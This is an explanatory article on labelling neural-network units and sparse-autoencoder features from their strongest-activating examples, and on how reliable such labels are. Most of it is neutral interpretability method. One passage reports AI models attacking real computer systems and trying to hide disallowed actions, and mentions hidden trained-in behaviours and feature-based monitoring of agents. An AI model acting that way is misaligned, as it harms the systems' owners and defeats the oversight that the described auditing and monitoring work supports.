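# Labelling learned features from their most strongly activating examples: the method and how reliable the labels are

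## Neurons, learned features and what a label for one claims

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic, computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers along the way. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, but nobody decides what each one should stand for, so they have no names. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, commonly name one by searching a dataset for the examples on which it is largest and writing down what those examples have in common. Sometimes a person examines these examples, perhaps an expert in the subject of the data, but for language models, another language model often does this. People tend to read the resulting name as a description of what that part of the network does.

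### Units and their activations

A *unit* is any single internal quantity that someone labels, and its *activation* is its value on a given input. The most familiar kind of unit is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each unit in its convolutional layers is a small filter that slides across the picture and gives one number at every position. Together, the numbers from one filter form a channel, and a label for an image unit normally concerns the whole channel. Bau and colleagues say that a unit *fires* at a position when its activation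 there is in the top 1 percent of its values across all positions and images. Unit 150 of the last convolutional layer fires on aeroplanes. The training data had no aeroplane label, only scene names such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and photographs of those scenes don't always contain a plane. To check the unit, the researchers used a separate collection of object photographs and guessed "aeroplane" whenever its peak activation passed 23.4. This rule distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, where chance is 50 percent.

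In a language model, a unit has one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched Pythia, a family of open language models, for neurons that track particular properties of text. One neuron in the seventh layer of the billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in code written in the programming language Go. Many other languages use the same keyword, but the neuron does not fire on it there. Its activation depends on the context as well as the token.

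### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

Many neurons, unlike these, respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on picturing what image networks respond to, showed a unit in the network InceptionV1 that fires on two types of animal face and also on car bodies. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the same unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it responds to these as separate things rather than to some subtle shape that cats and cars share. They base this on synthetic images, which a computer adjusts step by step to raise the unit's activation. The images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each of them recognisable.

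A unit that responds to several kinds of input that seem unrelated is *polysemantic*. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers). Any short name for such a neuron leaves out most of its behaviour. Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to trace how neurons feed into each other. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

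The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, with each neuron taking part in several combinations. Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show that neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Their example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly in A and spreads its prediction evenly over three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token) is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always spreads its prediction evenly over two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training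 reduces the loss, so here it favours the neuron that fires in two contexts.

If single neurons mix their meanings, one response is to look for better units in the same layer. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few active *features* out of many. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes the features and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

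$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $n$ activations at some place in the model, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is a list of $m$ feature activations, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The autoencoder learns the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$ and penalises the total size of the feature activations, which leaves most of them at zero on any one input. Each feature has a direction, its column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation.

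The idea is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, traces it to work in neuroscience and signal processing on expressing a signal as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The older algorithms usually run a new search for the right entries for each input, which is too slow for a modern language model, but the encoder estimates them in a single pass.

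Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations and obtained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The autoencoders don't name these features, so somebody has to look at what feature 3450, for example, fires on before labelling it. Autoencoders may be less necessary than they seemed, since Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons in current language models have one main function, but the neurons would still need labels.

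### Prototypes and labels

A *prototype*, or top-activating example, is a real example from a dataset that is among those activating a unit most strongly. For an image unit it is a photograph or a patch of one, and for a text unit it is a passage with the firing token marked. A *label* is the short description in human terms that someone assigns to the unit. (The word "prototype" also turns up in a different practice, where engineers build a classifier that decides by comparing each input with stored prototypes; those are working parts of the classifier, while the prototypes of a unit are examples that a researcher collects afterwards.)

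Two sensible labels for one unit can disagree. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared labels from people with labels from an algorithm. People wrote phrases after seeing a unit's top image patches. The algorithm picked from a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, according to how well each concept overlapped with the regions where the unit fired. For one unit in a scene classifier, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk". For another unit, people wrote "windows" and the algorithm chose "chequered". A photograph of a pedestrian crossing fits both "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk", but a photograph of a Venetian blind fits only "horizontal lines". The two labels therefore imply different predictions about images that may not be among the top patches, and studying those patches more closely won't necessarily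 show which label is right.

The best available label can also be a loose fit. Unit 150 was labelled an aeroplane detector because "aeroplane" was its best match among 1,825 concepts. The unit fired and an aeroplane was present in 9.0 percent of the image positions where at least one of the two occurred.

### What makes a unit fire, and what it contributes

The label "Arabic script" can mean that text in Arabic script activates the feature, which is a claim about the feature's input. It can also mean that the feature, when active, makes the model more likely to produce Arabic script, which is a claim about the feature's output. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

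Bricken and colleagues tested the two separately for a feature of exactly this kind. On the input side, Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share depends heavily on how active it is: 25 percent when the feature barely fires, and 98 percent when its activation is above 5. Prototypes come from the top of this range, so a person who saw only them would take the label to be nearly perfect. There are gaps in the other direction as well. The feature fails to fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different Arabic-script feature fires instead. An input claim thus has two halves, that what fires the unit fits the label and that what fits the label fires the unit. If one treats the label as a prediction of when the unit fires, the label's recall measures the first half and its precision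 the second. (Gurnee and colleagues treat the neuron as the predictor instead, and the two words then change places.)

The output side needed its own test because an autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on what the model later does with them. It could in principle learn a regularity in the text that plays no part in the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues therefore set the feature to zero and ran the rest of the model, which is called *ablation*. The model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse, and the only tokens the feature had been making less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share, so the two claims agree in this case.

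A description of what activates a neuron can miss the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and on both prompts the neuron raises the probability of the token "John". The inputs alone look unrelated, and the automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

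A label can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a unit even if the unit has little effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on French text in Pythia models of several sizes. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and by 0.2 percent in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. "French" may describe the inputs of both neurons equally well, but the larger model's neuron explains very little of how that model handles French.

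Bau and colleagues asked whether a unit in an image network that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role in the network's decisions. In their scene classifier, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had matched the concepts snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing only those four of the layer's 512 units lowered the network's accuracy in deciding whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. They also studied a network that generates pictures. A unit there that lines up with trees can't be detecting them, because the network computes the unit's value before the picture exists. A label for it is therefore mainly an output claim. The researchers tested this claim by removing 20 tree units, which eliminated more than half of the tree pixels in the generated scenes.

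### What people want labels for, and what a wrong one costs

One use of labels is deciding where to look for flaws in a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team increasingly investigates why a model misbehaved, after incidents that included attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide disallowed actions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons using their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what each contributes to the output. These neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in models by further training. A wrong label can lead an investigator to an unrelated unit, or make the unit responsible for the problem sound harmless. The second error is probably worse, because following up a bad lead tends to expose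 the mistake, whereas an investigator has little reason to re-examine a unit labelled "punctuation". Audits depend especially on what a label claims about a unit's effect on the output, because they aim to find what caused the behaviour.

Labels can also serve scientific discovery. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, counts a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and it takes concepts to be descriptions in ordinary language. The hope is that some of these descriptions will be new to the people reading them. Olah and colleagues give a modest example: units that fire where an image has fine detail on one side and only coarse variation on the other. The researchers hadn't anticipated these units, which seem to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. A wrong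 label produces a false hypothesis, which takes at least one experiment to refute. A familiar label can also hide a discovery, as would have happened if someone had glanced at the top images for these units and written "blurry background".

Monitoring uses labels more directly, by raising an alarm when a certain unit fires. One reason for current interest in it, according to Lindsey, is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A monitor is reliable only if the input claim holds well beyond the prototypes. If the unit also fires on innocent text, the operators get false alarms and may learn to ignore them. If it doesn't fire on some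 of the text that the label covers, the monitor misses that text and the operators get no sign of it.

Careful researchers don't base an important label only on the examples that activate a unit most strongly. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments for calling a family of units in InceptionV1 curve detectors. One relied on strongly activating photographs, and others relied on synthetic curves, rotated photographs and an inspection of how later layers use the units. Even so, they did not rule out that some rare second kind of input also makes these units fire.

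The support for a label based on prototypes alone can be very weak. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". They looked up its 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens of text, and in 16 of them it fired on the same two letters in German words that begin with "Schönhe". The obvious label from that list would miss nearly everything the neuron does. The same procedure would have given a good label for the Arabic-script feature.

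## How a unit is labelled from its strongest examples, step by step

### Choosing the units and the corpus

A sparse autoencoder can have a million features, and few projects label them all. Which ones to label depends on the purpose. Estimating how interpretable the features are in general requires a random sample, but many features may never fire on the texts at hand. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how choices in the procedure affect label scores, set a target of 250 active features per test. This took a random draw of 300 features for the language model Pythia, but 2,000 for another model, Apertus.

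Other projects choose features deliberately. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) selected 100 of 8,192 features from an aircraft classifier, based on how strongly each fired on the 50 image patches that activated it most. This is a reasonable way to find clear cases, but the features that fire most strongly may also be the easiest to name, so the 100 may not resemble the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on the 100 features whose removal damaged the model most and, for comparison, on 100 active features chosen at random.

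Many researchers also discard features that fire too often or too rarely. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained autoencoders on the music generator MusicGen and kept only the features that fire in 1 to 25 percent of tracks. For text, *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite a passage to activate a chosen feature, leaves out features that fire more than 2 percent or less than 0.001 percent of the time. A rare feature provides too few examples to compare, and one that fires on a quarter of inputs probably can't be described by a short label. But these filters remove some of the units that are hardest to label, so the success rate among the remaining features doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

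The corpus limits what a label can describe. A feature for Korean legal terms will look dead in a collection of English novels, or will get a label from whatever weakly activates it there. The corpus's size also matters. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting neurons, used about 20 million tokens of text, while *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 billion to label features in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ten strongest examples are a much smaller fraction of the larger corpus, so they come from closer to the top of the unit's activation range.

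Zhuo and colleagues used text that the autoencoder had not seen in training, and Sharma also took examples from held-out photographs. This lowers the risk that the strongest examples are simply ones that the autoencoder has fitted unusually well. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, instead takes its examples from the same words used to train the autoencoder.

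Anyone who plans to test the labels should also set aside examples that weren't used to write them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, each with about 500,000 tokens. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a split by patient, which is stricter than a split by report because two reports on one patient can share a lot of wording.

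### Turning activations into a ranked list

The researcher now runs the network on every example and records the unit's activation at each token, image position or moment of sound. Let $a_u(x,t)$ be the activation of unit $u$ at position $t$ of example $x$, which has $T_x$ positions. Ranking whole examples requires one number for each, usually the maximum or the mean:

$$s_u(x) = \max_t a_u(x,t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_u(x) = \frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} a_u(x,t)$$

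The prototypes are the $k$ examples in the corpus $D$ with the highest scores:

$$P_k(u) = \underset{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = k}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{x \in S} s_u(x)$$

With $k = 1$ this is the single strongest example, $\arg\max_{x \in D} s_u(x)$.

The following passages and numbers are invented. They belong to an imaginary feature of a language model, and each word counts as one token.

| Passage | Where the feature fires | Maximum | Mean |
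|---|---|---|---|
| A. Simmer the sauce for 20 minutes | minutes (9.1) | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| B. SIMMER the sauce for 20 minutes | minutes (9.0) | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| C. Bake for 45 minutes then rest for 10 minutes | minutes (8.6), minutes (7.6) | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| D. Roast the lamb for three hours | hours (8.2) | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| E. The trial lasted three weeks | weeks (3.9) | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| F. She held her breath for a minute | minute (3.1) | 3.1 | 0.4 |
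| G. The sauce is too salty | nowhere | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by maximum puts A first, while ranking by mean puts C first because the feature fires twice in it. In general, the maximum favours examples with one sharp peak, and the mean favours examples in which the unit stays active. Singh and colleagues chose the mean because a token in MusicGen lasts about 20 milliseconds, which is too short for a listener to interpret. They averaged each feature's activation over a whole track, and most tracks last about ten seconds. A feature that fires only on a single cymbal crash would therefore get a low average, even on a track that contains one.

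Sharma avoided the choice by ranking patches instead of whole photographs. The layer divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, and each of the 49 patches counts as a separate example, so one photograph can appear on the list several times.

### Positive and negative activations

Ranking from the largest number down assumes that large positive activations are the ones that matter. This is harmless for an autoencoder feature that ends in a ReLU, since it never goes below zero. It is riskier for neurons in many current language models, which are *gated*. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$, and its activation is

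$$\text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish resembles ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. The activation is positive when the two sums have the same sign. When both are negative, the gate's factor is at most about 0.28 in size, so such examples seldom reach the top of an ordinary list.

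Gerstner and Schütze therefore collect the 16 strongest examples for each combination separately. They illustrate this with a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B, whose output weights push the model towards the word "again". Where both sums are positive, they found no obvious pattern. The strongest example is on the token "door" and the second strongest is on the last piece of "volcanoes". In 67.7 percent of cases the gate is positive and the other sum negative, which makes the activation negative, and the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17.3 percent of cases both sums are negative, and "again" is often the correct next word, or at least a plausible one, as it is after "once".

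Someone with only the usual list would have seen "door" and "volcanoes" and given up. Gerstner and Schütze present this neuron as an illustration, so it isn't clear how many others behave this way. A precaution that takes less work is to write two labels. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) prompts a language model for one description of a neuron's positive activations and another of its negative ones, each at most 50 words, although the descriptions are based on the neuron's weights and not on example texts.

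### Duplicates, and how many examples to keep

Web text often repeats, so the top of a ranked list may hold several copies of one passage. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method that trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction, uses existing labels as training data and checks them against cleaned lists of examples. Cleaning treats two snippets as the same if they differ only in capital letters or spacing, and keeps up to 12 distinct ones. In the invented table, this rule removes B, so with $k = 3$ the list changes from A, B and C to A, C and D. The first list suggests the label "minutes in recipes", but the second also includes "hours", so "cooking times" is a better label.

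Exact matching won't catch everything. It would have left in all the "Schönhe" examples that dominated the Pythia neuron's list, unless the surrounding sentences were also the same. Gerstner and Schütze add a different safeguard by listing each text only once, even if the neuron fires strongly at several places in it.

The number of top examples used to label a unit varies between studies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* calls ten standard. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used 15 images per unit in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which traces what a language model learns from its own training answers, used the top 15 answers per feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 40 passages, Sharma used 50 patches, and *BehaviorBox* used up to 50 words.

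Singh and colleagues chose ten clips as a compromise, a rule of thumb meant to approximate the most common kind of sound that activates the feature. They reason that the clip that activates a feature most may be atypical of the clips that activate it, so a label based on that clip alone could describe an unusual case. Adding clips makes the set more likely to be representative, but each further clip activates the feature less, and at some point the weaker examples add mostly noise.

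The argument holds for a single odd clip, but it is weaker when strong and weak activations differ systematically. If a feature fires on 1,000 clips, the ten strongest are only the top 1 percent and may not resemble those in the middle of the range. In the invented example, A, C and D are all recipes, and more recipes would not reveal that the feature also fires on the length of a trial.

One remedy is to include examples from elsewhere in the activation range. Zhuo and colleagues found that the top examples were often so alike that the labeller focused on their shared wording, so they now show it five top examples and five random ones from the feature's other activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. For the imaginary feature, adding E and F changes the label from "cooking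 times" to "lengths of time, most strongly in recipes". Passage G, which doesn't activate the feature, shows that food alone isn't enough to activate it. Researchers on the radiology model also included non-activating examples, which made up half of the 50 per feature, but they drew the other half only from the top tenth of activations.

A feature can also have too few examples. *BehaviorBox* skips features with fewer than ten nonzero activations. It also drops some very weak examples from the top 50 by comparing each with the feature's strongest activation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* accepts features with as few as one example, but the labeller needs at least two to look for what they have in common.

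### Cropping and highlighting

A full document or photograph contains far more than what made the unit fire, so the next step is to trim it and mark the responsible part. For text, *SAEVerbalizer* keeps up to 18 tokens on either side of the token with the strongest activation. It marks that token and every stretch where activation reaches at least 60 percent of the peak. The labels for language-specific features are based on windows of 32 tokens.

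Cropping an example text can remove the words that caused the activation. In a language model that reads from left to right, an activation depends on the token and everything before it, so the cause may lie well before the window. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that some published example texts no longer activated their own features, probably because the texts had been shortened. The researchers excluded every feature that fewer than 90 percent of its example texts still activated. Other labelling projects could easily check for this problem by running the network again on the cropped text, which takes little compute.

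Text after the strongest token can't have caused the activation, but it can show what the unit helps to predict. Gerstner and Schütze display two tokens beyond it, and the "again" neuron's pattern is visible only because the next word is shown. In the radiology study, the labeller was given all the text up to the token plus the next 100 characters, a length the researchers chose by trial.

For images, Hernandez and colleagues highlighted the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 1 percent. Sharma saved each patch along with the whole photograph, since a small square of grey metal could come from an engine or a wing. But seeing the whole photograph can tempt the labeller to name the aircraft instead of the part. Some of Sharma's features could be labelled either way. One fires mainly on rear landing gear, but its strongest examples all come from the Boeing 737.

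### What the labeller sees and writes

Hernandez and colleagues hired people through an online marketplace for small jobs, after a short qualification test. They asked annotators to describe everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, and warned them that the regions might show one thing or several. Each description took about 30 seconds. Three people described each of some 20,000 units, and their answers often differed. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the network, as measured by BERTScore, which compares sentences by meaning and gives identical ones a score of 1. Part of the difference is only in wording, but the researchers could not have detected any of it with a single annotator per unit.

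Zhuo and colleagues give the labeller three kinds of information besides the examples: the activation at each highlighted token, the ten tokens that the feature most promotes and the ten it most suppresses in the model's output, and the depth of the feature's layer. Activation values let the labeller give more weight to strong examples. Output tokens can help when a feature's inputs seem to have no clear pattern, and they instruct the labeller to use a label such as "Say however" when the output gives the clearer signal. But a reader then can't always tell whether a label describes the feature's input, its output or a blend of the two.

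The prompt includes a note that early layers tend to hold surface patterns and late layers tend to hold output features. The labeller is meant to use this only as a tiebreaker, but a later count of label types by layer could still partly reflect the note.

A labeller may also see existing labels. In the music study, people listened to three clips for each feature, picked the best of several machine-written labels and rated their confidence. They could also add a label of their own. Choosing a label is quicker than writing one, but it gives weaker evidence because people may accept a label they would never have thought of themselves.

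Labels vary in how specific they are, and some features get no label. Sharma's labels separate a dominant pattern from secondary ones. One, for example, lists flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that cover its flap mechanism) as the dominant pattern, with weaker activations on various parts of the fuselage. Zhuo and colleagues ask for two to six words and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. They forbid vague endings such as "-related" or "tokens", and the labeller must answer "Uninterpretable" if no pattern holds. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a labelling method called *np_max-act* that forces short labels from the top token and 24 tokens of text around it. Its recent labels included "common words or tokens" and "cute", which it gave to three features, each in a different layer of one model.

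The option to answer "no pattern" matters a great deal in practice. *SAEVerbalizer* checked Neuronpedia's labels before relying on them, inspecting 200 random features from one autoencoder for the language model Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples had nothing coherent in common. It judged the existing label accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. These counts rest on the researchers' own reading of the top examples, and another autoencoder may do better. Still, all 155 features had a label on Neuronpedia, and a visitor who read only the labels could not have told which features lacked a pattern.

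### A language model in the expert's place

In automated labelling, a program pastes the examples into a prompt, asks a language model what they have in common and stores the answer. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 this way. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, but today's models are much stronger, so that comparison is weak evidence about current labels.

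The main reason for the switch is to save labour. Singh and colleagues calculated the listening time for one autoencoder with 65,536 features. If 1 percent of them are active, listening to ten ten-second clips for each of those features (about 655) takes 18 hours, not including the time needed to choose labels. They had the multimodal model Gemini listen to the clips and return tags, a confidence score for each tag and an overall label.

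Cost is rarely an obstacle to labelling features. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. In the study of language-specific features, labelling 540 features with GPT-4.1 cost about $5, and scoring the labels cost another $45.

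A machine labeller can generalise too far from the examples. *SAEVerbalizer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest token is consistently "forever". The label implies that "eternal" and "everlasting" will also activate the feature, which the examples don't support. The top examples that Zhuo and colleagues describe led to the opposite error, a label that stays too close to the examples' wording.

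Labels can also be true but generic. For one image unit that responds to text on screens, people in the study by Hernandez and colleagues wrote descriptions that amounted to "text". When the researchers trained a network on the human descriptions to label new units, they corrected for this by choosing the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of example images, $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe them with $d$, $p(d)$ is the probability of that description for any unit, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that "text" has probability 0.10 given the images and 0.05 in general, while "text on screens" has 0.08 and 0.001. The first scores −1.70 and the second −1.14, so the more specific label wins even though people would write it slightly less often.

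A language model can replace an expert only for material it can process. GPT-4o labelled the radiology features from text alone, with a placeholder for each X-ray. Adding the report's written findings did not increase the number of interpretable features. A radiologist would have looked at the X-ray and could have noticed a pattern that no report mentions.

Careful researchers present their labels as tentative. *SAEVerbalizer* warns against treating its output as verified descriptions, because the model may have inherited errors from the labels it learned from. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) use features to monitor whether an AI agent is about to take a risky action. They call their labels "brief interpretability anchors" and use Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check, not as ground truth. One of the features that best predicted the risk of an agent's next action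 is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges". An auditor who saw that label in an alert would have to go back to the examples to find out what had triggered it.

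## Why strong examples can suggest the wrong label: the theoretical case

### Precision, recall and F1

A unit can fail to fire on inputs that fit its label, and it can fire on inputs that don't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found both errors in a neuron of the language model GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week". The neuron fires in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day.

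Let $L$ be the set of inputs in a corpus that fit the label, and $U$ the set on which the unit fires. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap U|}{|L|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap U|}{|U|} \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. All three depend on someone deciding which inputs fit the label, and labels written in ordinary language can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, depending on the context.

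*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why one needs both precision and recall. The example has an imaginary neuron that fires on pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
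| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". A common check on a label is to show people the unit's top examples and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this check measures only recall. It also covers only the strongest activations, and a label as vague as "a picture" would pass it.

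Some papers report a feature's *sensitivity*, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* defines as the probability that the feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples. This is the label's precision, except that the texts have to resemble the examples instead of matching a written label. The name treats the feature as a detector. In statistics, sensitivity is another word for recall, which is the share of relevant inputs a detector picks up (*Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study*, 2015). According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic has used "specificity" for the chance that a concept is present when a feature fires.

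| Share | If the label predicts the unit | If the unit detects the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Of inputs that fit the label, those on which the unit fires | precision | recall, sensitivity |
| Of inputs on which the unit fires, those that fit the label | recall | precision, Anthropic's "specificity" |

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng have used both conventions. They followed the left-hand column in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and later the right-hand column in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

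A feature whose examples have an obvious theme can still fail to fire on many similar texts. The sensitivity study had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain this. People judged a sample of the texts that had failed to activate a feature and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of real examples.

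### A unit that fires on two topics

In the following invented case, a corpus has 100,000 passages and a unit fires on 2,000 of them.

| Topic | Passages in the corpus | Passages on which the unit fires | Typical activation | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 9 | 1,800 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3.5 | 6,300 |
| Anything else | 97,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 20 strongest examples all concern A, so the labeller writes "A". This label has a recall of 200/2,000, or 10 percent, a precision of 200/1,000, or 20 percent, and an F1 of about 0.13. Examples about A account for 1,800 of the unit's total activation of 8,100, or 22 percent. The label "B" would have had an F1 of 0.9 and "A or B" an F1 of 0.8, but a labeller who saw only the top 20 would not write either.

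Simple accuracy would not reveal the problem. The label "A" agrees with the unit on 97.4 percent of passages, because most passages neither concern A nor activate the unit. A label that fits no passage would agree on 98 percent.

"A" could still be the more useful label if only strong firings affect the model's output. Suppose the next layer subtracts 5 from the unit's activation and replaces negative results with zero. The unit then passes on about 4 for passages about A and nothing for passages about B, so someone who wants to know what the unit does should ignore B. If the next layer instead uses the activation in proportion to its size, 78 percent of what the unit passes on comes from passages about B. One can't tell from the activations which case is true, so one has to intervene on the unit and measure the output.

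Counting only activations above 5 as firing would raise the label's recall to 100 percent, but its precision would stay at 20 percent because the unit would still not fire on 800 of the 1,000 passages about A. This makes the unit a poor monitor for A. Perhaps it responds to a narrower subject within A that the labeller didn't notice.

### Where the wrong label comes from

In the invented case, the label is wrong because the strongest examples are an unrepresentative part of what activates the unit. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a milder version in a feature from a news classifier. The feature's strongest examples are about atomic bombs and nuclear weapons, while its weaker examples are about troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan and a plan to create autonomous states. The paper describes it as common for a feature's strongest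 examples to have a clear focus and its weaker ones to be noisier.

This error is easy to catch when the weaker firings are numerous. A passage picked at random from those that activate the invented unit has a 90 percent chance of being about B. A rare second meaning is harder to catch. If it accounts for 2 percent of firings, a random sample of 20 will contain no examples of it about two-thirds of the time.

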